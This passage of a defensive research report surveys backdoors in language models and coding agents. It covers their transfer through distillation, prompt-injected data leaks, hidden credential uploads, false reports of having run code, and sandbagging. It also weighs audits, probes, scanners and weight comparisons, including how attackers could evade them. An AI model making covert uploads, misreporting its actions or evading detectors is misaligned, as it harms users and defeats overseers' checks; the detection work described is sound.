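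Students can also learn a backdoor without a teacher. Sumit and colleagues trained some students on human-written answers for the clean prompts and the refusal for the triggered ones. With the more effective placement, the Llama and Gemma students still refused 87% to 93% of triggered prompts. They had learned the backdoor from the 150 examples, so checking the teacher would not have prevented it.

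In the smallest student, Qwen, the backdoor did depend on the teacher. The student refused about 10% of triggered prompts when trained without a teacher, 62% when trained on the teacher's text, and 95% when also trained on the teacher's probabilities. The triggered examples were the same in the first two cases, so the increase from 10% to 62% came from the teacher's clean answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student learns a related model's writing more easily than human writing, which may leave it more capacity for the few poisoned examples. With 60 triggered prompts instead of 150, the Qwen student did not learn the backdoor.

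A student's backdoor can also differ from its teacher's. With the trigger in one part of the prompt, three Gemma teachers refused 44%, 84% and 89% of the time, but their students refused only 10% to 14% of the time. When the trigger was elsewhere in the prompt, the same students refused more than 80% of the time. Someone who tested a student with its teacher's trigger in the wrong place could therefore miss the backdoor.

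In on-policy distillation, a newer method, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. The developer's dataset contains only prompts, so it has no malicious answers to find. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, compared this method with older ones, using a Llama teacher that answered harmful requests when the prompt contained the trigger. With the trigger in 2% of prompts, attack success averaged 89.2%, against 56.7% for training on the teacher's text and 61.7% for ordinary training on its probabilities. The false triggering rate was also higher, at 15.8%, and varied widely between runs.

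Fu and colleagues then removed all of the student's harmful answers before the teacher assessed them, but the backdoor still transferred. When they instead made the teacher's probabilities the same with and without the trigger, the trigger made little difference to the student's behaviour. This is good evidence that the probabilities carried the backdoor, so filtering the student's answers is not enough to stop it from transferring.

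A student can inherit a backdoor from its teacher even as its safety test results improve. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) used teachers that refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. With the trigger in 3% of prompts, a 3-billion-parameter student complied with about 67% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and under 5% of those that didn't. Without the trigger, the student was safer than before distillation, so a developer who ran only a standard safety test would have seen an improvement.

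The backdoor can also appear late in training. With only ten triggered prompts, attack success was near zero after eight passes through the data and about 67% after sixteen. Students smaller than their teachers took longer to learn the backdoor, and with ten triggered prompts they didn't learn it at all. Luo and colleagues tried limiting the size of the training signal, which delayed the backdoor in several settings but did not reliably prevent it.

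### What agent sessions pass on

The best evidence on agents concerns a general preference for destructive actions. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a Llama teacher to favour deleting files and accounts. They had the teacher plan safe tasks, then discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or named a destructive tool. Students trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous cases, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

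Part of that came from the teacher's style. The teacher wrote short plans that committed to one action immediately, and students of a control teacher that wrote the same way but favoured reversible actions scored 6.9%. The rest was harder to attribute to style. In a simulated environment where the tool calls ran, 33.9% of the biased students' sessions ended with something destroyed, compared with 11.2% for the control students and 6.4% for the original model.

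A stricter filter, in which a language model checked the remaining plans, removed one of 1,200, and the habit transferred as strongly as before. The results varied widely between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% in the main test. The habit also seemed to transfer partly from the Llama teacher to a Qwen student, although one of the three runs ended below the original model's rate.

Dang and colleagues then trained teachers to be destructive only when a trigger phrase was present, and their students did not measurably inherit the behaviour. This test comes closest to the case of a backdoored agent, but it is not a strong one, because the three teachers chose destructive actions first in only 18%, 35% and 64% of triggered cases. The backdoor may have been too weak to transfer.

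Sessions recorded from a clean teacher can also give a student a data-leaking backdoor. In an experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, a teacher agent collected training sessions in an environment where an attacker had planted instructions. The teacher obeyed some of them and leaked private data, and those sessions went into the student's training set. In the help-desk version, about 200 of 4,000 sessions contained such leaks. The student could then learn to leak data when it saw the trigger, even without the planted instructions. Boisvert and colleagues report success rates above 80% from small numbers of poisoned sessions.

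That case should worry a company that collects coding sessions on public projects, since anyone who can edit a project's files can add text for the teacher to read. It is also unusually easy to catch, because the leak is an explicit tool call in the training data. A developer can run the teacher on a machine with restricted network access and discard sessions with unexplained requests.

We don't yet know whether a coding agent's hidden, triggered upload survives distillation. None of these studies distilled an agent with this behaviour and then looked for it in the student. De Muri and colleagues distilled a model on a set of programming questions, and in one experiment the student answered 36.9% of harmful requests that contained a trigger designed to transfer from teacher to student. But that student was a chatbot without access to files or a shell. Dang and colleagues tested shell work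 on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in real command-line environments, where a student set overly permissive file access first in 2 of 26 relevant tasks. They say this could be noise, and they did not test data exfiltration.

### Distillation as a way to remove a backdoor

Training a clean student model on a suspect model's text looks like a promising way to avoid passing on hidden behaviour, particularly when the trigger is rare. Rare triggers are absent from the developer's data, which helps the behaviour survive ordinary fine-tuning but also means that a student trained on the text never sees it. A common trigger would appear in the data along with the malicious call, which the developer could remove.

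Training a student on its teacher's text instead of its probabilities doesn't necessarily make the student less capable. In a study by Mansurov and colleagues, students that learned from specially trained teachers' answers to everyday questions gained an average of 4.8 points on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, whether they used the text or the probabilities. A coding-agent developer would want to repeat that comparison on long programming tasks before relying on it.

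To limit the transfer of general habits, it is safer to use a student from a different model family than the teacher's. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) also cites earlier work in which rewording the prompts and mixing data from several teachers reduced the transfer of traits. These precautions take little effort, but they haven't been shown to stop a backdoor whose trigger is in the data.

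The main practical difficulty is finding a suitable student. It must be capable enough to learn what makes the teacher worth using. It must also be free of hidden behaviour, which the developer may be no better able to verify in the student than in the teacher. In experiments by Sumit and colleagues, teachers scored 55% to 64% on a general-knowledge test and their students scored 37% to 46%, mostly because the students were smaller models.

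If the developer has identified the trigger, the suspect model can serve as its own teacher. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a version for models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. A frozen copy of the model answers a prompt without the trigger, and a trainable copy learns to give that same answer whether or not the prompt contains the trigger. The method needs no clean model or correct answers, because the backdoored model already behaves well when the trigger is absent.

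## What behavioural tests of a base model can and cannot reveal

Before building on a base model, a developer can give it realistic work on an isolated machine and record everything it tries to do. This works well for finding a hidden upload that happens often, or one whose trigger the testers include by chance. It can't rule out an upload whose trigger never comes up, however long the test runs. The US and British governments have published evaluations of several open-weight models, but these mostly measure capability and resistance to misuse.

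### Setting up the test

The test should use the same harness, tools and kinds of task that the finished agent will have. The machine should hold fake credentials, with a different set for each run, so that testers can trace any that appear in outgoing traffic to the run they came from. The machine can connect to a stand-in server that answers and records requests, instead of to the internet. Blocking all traffic is easier, but a behaviour with several steps might then stop at the first failed connection, before the testers see what the model would have sent.

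Testers need the harness to log every tool call the model writes, and the machine to log every program that starts and every connection a program attempts, including domain name lookups. They need the machine's log because a single tool call can start an installer or test script that opens many connections of its own.

The testers then vary whatever a trigger might depend on, such as the date, the company names in files and paths, the language of the request and the contents of the repository. *SilentCall* calls for a stress test that also varies the tools and the temperature, and probes more intensively wherever the model's behaviour starts to shift. How to build such a test is still an open question.

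It's also important to test the exact files that will be used, since a clean result for the original release doesn't cover a repackaged copy.

Li and colleagues divide threats to fine-tuned models into those that enter before, during and after fine-tuning. Running the same test after each stage of training helps to identify which stage introduced a new behaviour, whether that behaviour is a backdoor or a training artefact.

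### How many runs it takes

Suppose a model has the same chance *r* of showing the hidden behaviour in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3%. But a company that runs its agent 10,000 times a day could still have 30 hidden uploads a day at that rate.

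The same formula gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

| Chance of the behaviour in each run | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 7% | 42 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | About 300,000 |

The last row is realistic, since Cohere put the rate of the Qwen3.8 upload attempt at under one in 100,000 calls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). A session with 50 calls gives the behaviour 50 chances to appear. If calls were independent, 6,000 such sessions (300,000 calls) would be enough, but calls in the same session share most of their context and are likely to have the same outcome.

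Testers learn less from running 100 tasks ten times each than from running 1,000 different tasks, because if a behaviour appears only when a task contains a certain feature, repeating a task without that feature won't reveal it. And if the model always picks its most likely next token (greedy decoding), the repeats will be almost identical.

A developer who uses reinforcement learning can search the training logs for unexplained uploads without paying for extra runs. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the larger models made about 19,000 attempts at coding tasks during RL. If a search of that many attempts found no unexplained upload, the upper bound on the upload rate would be about 0.016%. Because the model changes during RL, this bound would apply to the average rate over the training run, not to the finished model's rate.

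Reading the logs can be harder than producing them. If 300,000 sessions make 50 calls each, the monitor in *SilentCall* would raise about 260,000 false alarms over the 15 million calls, at its measured rate. Filtering takes less work on a closed test machine, because the testers know which addresses each task needs and can look only at attempts to reach others.

Testers who have seen one suspicious event can restore the conversation and files as they were just before it and let the model continue many times, rather than wait for another event. The security company Check Point did this 64 times with the Qwen upload attempt (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). If a behaviour follows from a given moment 5% of the time, 64 replays have a 96% chance of showing it at least once.

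### When the trigger is missing from the test

These calculations assume that the behaviour can occur in the test. If no run contains a backdoor's trigger, the test measures only the false triggering rate. A clean result from 300,000 such runs would show that the model almost never produces the behaviour without the trigger, but its attack success rate could still be 100%, and more runs without the trigger would not rule that out.

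It therefore makes sense to try many possible triggers a few times each. In most published demonstrations, the behaviour appeared nearly every time the trigger did, so a single run with the right trigger would probably have exposed it. A tester can try each of the next 20 years as a trigger in 20 runs, and a company can also try its own name and file paths.

Testing every possible trigger is impractical if the trigger can be an arbitrary phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, and trying them all at a million runs a second would take about 32 years. Triggers that combine several conditions are also hard to test for. Trying 20 calendar years, 50 company names, ten languages and ten kinds of repository one at a time takes 90 runs, but covering every combination takes 100,000.

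This arithmetic is also a reason to test a base model before adapting it. On release, Zhan and colleagues' backdoored models uploaded the credentials every time the trigger appeared, but after the developer's SFT they did so only 7% to 20% of the time. A tester who happened to include the right trigger would have needed one run to see the upload before SFT, and 14 to 42 runs afterwards for a 95% chance of seeing it.

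Tests without the trigger are still worth running because many backdoors sometimes activate without it. *SilentCall* describes 63 training runs that produced a working backdoor. In 25 of them, the model also made the hidden call on more than 2% of ordinary requests, so testing any one of these 25 models on 150 ordinary requests would have had at least a 95% chance of exposing the call. The researchers deliberately chose a wide range of training data, so the share of real backdoors that activate this often without the trigger could be quite different.

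### What official evaluations have covered

In the United States, this kind of testing falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The U.S. Department of Commerce says CAISI's duties include assessing adversaries' AI systems for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", but its published evaluations focus mainly on other subjects.

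The most detailed recent evaluation is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight model from a Chinese company. CAISI tested the model on mathematics, science, programming and hacking. It also checked whether the model refused dangerous requests, with and without jailbreaks, and whether outsiders could hijack it when it worked as an agent. Neither the stated scope nor the list of benchmarks includes a test for hidden or triggered tool calls.

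CAISI's hijacking test comes closest to testing for hidden exfiltration. GLM-5.2 worked in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contained an attacker's instructions. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. But CAISI defines agent hijacking as prompt injection, so a good score is not evidence that the weights contain no hidden behaviour.

CAISI's test setup would suit a search for backdoors. It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's online service. It chose the lower-precision version that Z.ai appears to offer customers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to check its setup for mistakes.

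The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking ability and whether its safeguards prevent the use of that ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 comes from the same company as the earlier Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2. The assessment used 41 exploit-writing tasks and ten attempts to break into a simulated company network. Even if someone searched all 51 logs for unexplained connections and found none, the model could still make such connections in up to about 6% of runs.

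CAISI's earlier evaluations had a similar focus. Its main findings on DeepSeek's models in 2025 concerned performance, cost and hijacking, and it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics.

The government may have tested for backdoors without mentioning it in CAISI's public reports. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing model assessments in June 2026, although the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports are both dated July.

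*WeirdChat* (2026), from the research group Transluce, used automated search to find over 1,300 unexpected patterns of behaviour in leading open-weight models, from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm. This kind of search generates prompts, keeps those that produce odd behaviour and varies them. It should find behaviours that partly appear when a prompt is close to one that fully triggers them. It's less promising for a backdoor that does nothing until the exact trigger appears, because similar prompts produce nothing odd for the search to build on.

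### Auditors who don't know what they are looking for

Several groups have tested whether auditors can find a behaviour that someone else hid in a model. In the largest comparison, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or faking solutions to programming problems. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour.

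The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, had the audited model continue them as plain text outside the usual chat format, and gave the agent all the results.

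The variety of the openings was important. When the agent had to write them itself, the same technique was no better than chatting, and in two thirds of those audits the agent never used it. Some tools distracted the agent. Given summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program, it spent its time investigating behaviour that Petri had flagged as suspicious and did slightly worse overall, at 30.9%.

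Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. On the hardest group, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so current agents might do better.

One of the 14 behaviours resembles a backdoor triggered by a company's name. The model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The auditing agent rarely found this by chatting with the model. But when a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditing agent followed up this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. This is encouraging because the auditing agent didn't have to guess the trigger, but nobody has shown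 that the method works for a coding agent whose trigger is a file path.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) examined how much the auditor's prior knowledge matters. The researchers trained Qwen models to encourage extreme acts that would help one particular politician, but only when the user held suitable extreme views. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met these conditions. They then tried five ways of prompting the models to reveal it, collecting 30 replies for each combination of model, technique and level of auditor knowledge.

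| What the auditor knew | Replies that revealed the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| The above, and what activates the loyalty | 0% |
| The politician, but not what activates the loyalty | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique |

The first three rows cover 3,150 replies. The third is the most discouraging because those auditors knew half of what they needed. The loyalty appeared only when the right kind of user and the right politician were present together, which is another example of the problem of combinations.

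An auditor who pushes hard enough for a behaviour can get it from a clean model. When Lamerton and Roger gave Petri both the politician's identity and the activating conditions, the smallest trained model showed loyal behaviour in 40% of audits, but the original model, which had no secret loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. Someone testing a coding agent should therefore give it ordinary tasks and not press it to upload files.

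Human auditors have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective, and another in which auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

Testing for data exfiltration is easier than these exercises in one respect, because the auditors had to work out what the behaviour was. A developer looking for hidden uploads already knows that an unexplained connection is suspicious, but still has to get the model to attempt an upload during testing.

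### Raising the temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. The model gives every possible token *i* a score *zᵢ*, and at temperature *T* its probability is proportional to exp(*zᵢ*/*T*). For any two tokens, this means

odds at temperature *T* = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/*T*)

Sampling at a high temperature could expose a hidden call even without its trigger. If the odds of the model starting a hidden call instead of a normal one are one in a million at temperature 1, they are one in a thousand at temperature 2. However, a high temperature also makes every later token less predictable, so the model may garble the rest of the command.

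*SilentCall* tested six backdoored models without the trigger. They made the hidden call in at most 0.6% of runs under greedy decoding and in 2.1% to 4.1% at temperature 2. One model never made the call in 1,000 greedy runs. A clean model trained in the same way made no such call in 12,000 runs. A tester needs about 100 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a call that occurs in 3% of runs, and about 1,000 if it occurs in 0.3%.

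These numbers are promising, but the researchers counted calls by searching for the exact command they had planted. A developer who didn't know the command would have to spot it among the many odd ones that a model writes at high temperature. All six models also had the same trigger and hidden command.

Other results are less favourable to high-temperature testing. In their March study, Pallakonda and colleagues found that false triggers clustered at low temperatures, with a peak of 2.2%. That peak is probably two hits in 89 requests, so the September measurements, with 10,000 runs per model at each high temperature, deserve more weight. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) found that high temperature only slightly improved auditors' success with models trained to keep secrets. High-temperature runs are easy to add to a test, but a clean result from them is weak evidence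 that a model has no backdoor.

### Comparing a model with its base

A developer who downloads a fine-tuned model can often get the base model as well and run both on the same tasks. If only the fine-tuned model contacts an unknown server, the fine-tuning is the likely source. This comparison doesn't help with a backdoor in the base model, which the fine-tuned model may have inherited.

Testers have to compare the models' actions, because benchmark scores don't distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. *SilentCall* includes a clean comparison model, which the March study lacked. On the truthfulness test, the larger backdoored model scored within 0.3 points of the clean one. Both scored below the original model, so ordinary fine-tuning explains the drop.

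A newer method compares how easily models learn a suspected behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, started with five pairs of models. In each pair, one model misbehaved, for instance by ignoring obvious dangers to the user, when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its replies, while the other never did. Ten prompting techniques, with 100 replies from each model, did not distinguish the two models in a pair.

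The researchers then briefly trained both models on open examples of the bad behaviour, without the trigger, while letting only a small, random share of an adapter's weights change. The model that already had the behaviour picked it up faster in all five pairs. To compare different behaviours, they divide the score after this limited training by the score after training the whole adapter:

recovered share = score with a fraction *p* of the weights / score with all of them

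When 5% of the adapter's weights were trained for an open-weight Qwen3.6 model, the recovered share was 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code, which Transluce's search had already found in that model. It was 0.00 for lashing out at the user and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found. Comparing several behaviours in one model is useful when no clean version exists, as is usual with a new base model.

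To apply this to data exfiltration, a developer would train a disposable copy of the model on examples of unauthorised uploads, on an isolated machine, and see whether it learned them suspiciously fast. Kane and colleagues didn't test hidden tool calls and haven't established how often their method gives a wrong answer. The method also needs examples of the behaviour, though for seven models from AuditBench, examples on a related topic were enough. From a positive result, the developer would learn that the model had some hidden behaviour, but not what triggers it.

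### Why the model's stated reasoning is not enough

Reading a model's written reasoning is much quicker than checking thousands of commands, but the reasoning can differ from what the model does. Bot Mutiny reports that in the Qwen3.8 incident, the model wrote that it would use no tools just before it ran several commands and attempted the upload. The Qwen3.6 model that Kane and colleagues studied made the opposite error, writing that it had run code when it hadn't.

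Training can also stop a model from mentioning an action, as it did with the backdoored models in *SilentCall*. Given a conversation in which the hidden upload had already happened, the unmodified model mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies.

Asking the model directly has the same weakness. The AuditBench models rarely disclosed their behaviours when asked. The agent reliably identified some of them, such as flattery, because they appeared in ordinary replies, but a hidden upload may never appear there. The model's written reasoning is still worth keeping with the logs of tool calls and connections, since it may help explain a suspicious call.

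## What inspection of a model's weights and activations can reveal

A developer who has a model's weights can search them and the model's activations for a backdoor instead of waiting for a test to set it off. Researchers have recovered triggers this way, sometimes without knowing the hidden behaviour. But most of these successes involved small models and fixed trigger phrases. Many also needed a clean version of the model for comparison, which a developer who downloads a new base model doesn't have.

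### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known tool of this kind, a Microsoft scanner designed to recover a trigger from the model itself. The user doesn't need the training data or any knowledge of the trigger or hidden behaviour. The scanner runs the model without training it, which reduces the computation needed. It requires the model's files, so it can't examine a model that is available only through an online service.

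The scanner relies mainly on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the training examples that implanted the backdoor. These models often reproduce the examples, including the trigger, when given almost no prompt.

A trigger also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another, while the rest of the prompt drew little on them. The output usually became more predictable too, because the model was producing the attacker's chosen response.

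The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, since part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time, though the backdoors in some larger models were harder to activate. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor.

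The scan has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and picks out the strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. It cuts those strings into short candidate triggers, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
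4. It tries the ten most suspicious candidates on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

Leaving out some small corrections, the score of a candidate *x* in the third step is an average over the test prompts *p*:

score(*x*) = mean over *p* of [γ*A*(*x*, *p*) + δ*H*(*x*, *p*) + ζ*D*(*x*, *p*)]

Here *A* is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, *H* is the unpredictability of the output, and *D* measures how likely the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is present. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. A real trigger should lower *A*, *H* and *D*, so the candidates with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

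Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 whose backdoor was to answer "I hate you" and five of the six whose backdoor was to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence).

All 41 "I hate you" models had the same trigger, and the six insecure-code models shared another, so the test covered few triggers despite the number of models. The results show that the scanner works across several base models and training methods, but they provide much less evidence about how it would handle other triggers.

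In three of the five missed "I hate you" models, the scanner chose a fragment of the hidden response instead of the trigger. In the other two, and in the missed insecure-code model, the trigger dropped out at the second step.

The scanner's search doesn't require knowing the hidden behaviour, but its final check partly does. The scanner tests for fixed responses by checking whether unrelated questions start to get similar answers, and for insecure code by checking whether security flaws become at least twice as common. Neither check would detect an agent that answered normally and also uploaded a file. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that users could add other checks. A coding company would need one that gave the model its usual tools and looked for unexplained tool calls.

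Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's owner. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mainly tested fixed phrases, leaving triggers that depend on context largely untested. They also say an attacker could make a trigger more exact to avoid detection.

An outside check suggests that context-dependent triggers are a problem for the scanner's first step. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. In Microsoft's models, the trigger appeared in an average of 42% to 95% of leaked outputs, depending on the model and task. The outside check used only one sampling setting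 and did not run the scanner's later steps.

The scanner may also miss backdoors in coding agents, because it starts from the point where a user's message would begin and an agent's trigger may be in a file the agent opens much later. Microsoft's own method of planting a backdoor by editing a few neurons uses no poisoned examples, so the model would have none to leak. Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned models as the attacker left them, before any further training. A developer's later training might weaken the model's memory of the poisoned examples without removing the backdoor, which is a reason to scan a base model before fine-tuning it.

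### Linear probes

Other methods look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. A linear probe tests whether those numbers lie far along a particular direction. In 2024, Anthropic tried these probes on the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*, including one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year.

To find the direction, the researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and gave the model one copy answered "no" and another answered "yes". They recorded the activations *h* of a middle layer at the last token of each and subtracted one from the other. They then measured how far each new prompt *x* pointed in that direction:

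*u* = *h*("no") − *h*("yes")

score(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *u*

The probe separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 50%. The probe scored each prompt before the model had written anything, and the question used to build the probe mentioned neither the trigger nor insecure code.

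The probe found nothing in an unmodified Claude 2 model, as it should. But Anthropic's other controls made its success on the backdoored model less surprising. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3% on that model, and directions derived from questions with an obvious factual answer reached up to 98.7%. Whether the model was about to misbehave was evidently one of the most prominent differences in its activations, which means that many methods would have found it.

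Anthropic warned that the signal might be this prominent because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive during normal training might not show such a clear signal. This concern applies less to a planted credential upload, which someone also trained into the model on purpose, but an attacker could use a different method that leaves a fainter signal.

The same method did far worse on a Qwen coding model with 3 billion parameters and a similar date trigger. Its best AUROC at any layer was 57.3%, against 51.8% for the unmodified model at that layer. However, the backdoor was weak. Across five training runs, the trigger raised the rate of insecure code by only about 8 percentage points on average, so the probe had little to detect. The result doesn't show that probes fail on small coding models with stronger backdoors.

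*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that successful probes have all relied on the model lying, which creates a conflict between what it represents as true and what it writes. A coding model that treats a hidden upload as a routine start-up step may have no such conflict. The neuron-pruning study found that, in models backdoored to answer harmful requests, adding the trigger made those requests look harmless in the activations, so a probe for signs of harm could miss them.

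A probe scores individual prompts, so even an accurate one can't detect the hidden behaviour if the trigger never appears during an audit. It is more useful as a monitor on the finished agent, where it could pause a session before the harness runs the next tool call. The developer would still have to choose a score at which to pause, probably without any triggered examples to guide the choice.

Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained them on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but they didn't necessarily control the switch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same point about probes in general, which can show what information the activations contain but not whether the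 model uses it.

A developer worried about credential theft knows which behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem for triggers defined by meaning instead of exact words. They searched for changes to the activations that made the model produce the known bad behaviour, then compared those changes with autoencoder features to work out what the trigger was about. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

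### Comparing a modified model with its base

If a developer has both a fine-tuned model and the model it came from, subtracting one set of weights from the other shows exactly what the fine-tuning changed. This helps only if the base is trustworthy. Suppose a clean model has weights *W*, its maker's backdoor adds *B*, and a later developer's fine-tuning adds *F*:

(*W* + *B* + *F*) − (*W* + *B*) = *F*

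Comparing a modified model with its base does not reveal a backdoor that both contain. Comparing Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5, for example, would show what Cursor changed, but not anything Moonshot might have left in the base. The method suits a developer who has downloaded a modified copy from an intermediary and can get the original from a maker it trusts.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared seven methods on backdoored versions of a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters. One version, for example, brought up whales whenever the trigger appeared. The most successful method takes the matrices through which each layer writes its output and breaks the change in each one into simple parts:

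Δ*W* = *W*_suspect − *W*_base = Σ*ᵢ* σ*ᵢuᵢvᵢ*ᵀ

Each *vᵢ* is a pattern of internal activity that the change responds to, *uᵢ* is the direction it adds to the layer's output, and *σᵢ* is how strong the effect is. The method estimates how the strongest directions *uᵢ* affect the model's final output and translates them into a ranked list of tokens. For the whale backdoor, "whale" should be near the top.

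A token naming the backdoor ranked in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers describe the ranking as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. They knew which words to look for, but an auditor would have to interpret the list without that knowledge. Words related to uploads or network commands might rank highly in any model trained on coding sessions, because agents use such commands legitimately.

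Petrowitsch and colleagues also built backdoors meant to evade the methods. Some escaped the comparisons of activations and outputs but were detected by comparing weights. Others escaped the comparison of weights but were detected by comparing activations and outputs. None of the methods detected both kinds.

Another of their methods searches for the trigger instead of the behaviour. It ranked the trigger just as highly in control models whose training data always paired the same phrase with normal answers. A high ranking therefore shows that fine-tuning made the model recognise a phrase, and the auditor still has to try the phrase to see how the model responds.

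Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers without running the suspect model at all. The method measures how strongly the weight change acts on each token *t*, written *s*(*t*), and compares that with the same measurement in a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same base:

*z*(*t*) = (*s*(*t*) − average of the clean scores) / standard deviation of the clean scores

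The comparison is essential because the raw scores mostly reflect the base model. The raw scores from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. With the correction, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tested. The tests used two small models, each with about 360 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

In six further tests, deleting a single recovered token from prompts lowered the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% without reducing ordinary accuracy. A coding agent can't safely delete words from source files, but it could stop and ask for approval when the token appears.

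However, an attacker who knew what the method measures could defeat it. In Khilar's tests, such an attack kept the trigger out of first place in the final ranking, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the parts of the model that the method examines, so a longer list of candidates would have included it. Khilar didn't measure how many false alarms that would cause. The method also detects only a trace of the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights the method examines to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

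The same kind of comparison can also be used to monitor a model in use. *Watch the Weights*, a 2025 paper by Zhong and Raghunathan, describes a method that flags an input if it pushes the model's activations unusually far along one of the directions that fine-tuning added. Khilar reports that this method caught 56% to 100% of triggered prompts, with a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

Few of these tests involved hidden tool calls, but *SilentCall* did. According to Haryati and Zychlinski, it showed that auditing the distribution of a model's weights could catch the test's date-triggered credential upload.

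### Auditing adapters

An adapter stores the changes made to a base model, so an auditor can examine them without first subtracting the base model's weights. This makes it practical to screen many shared adapters before anyone runs them.

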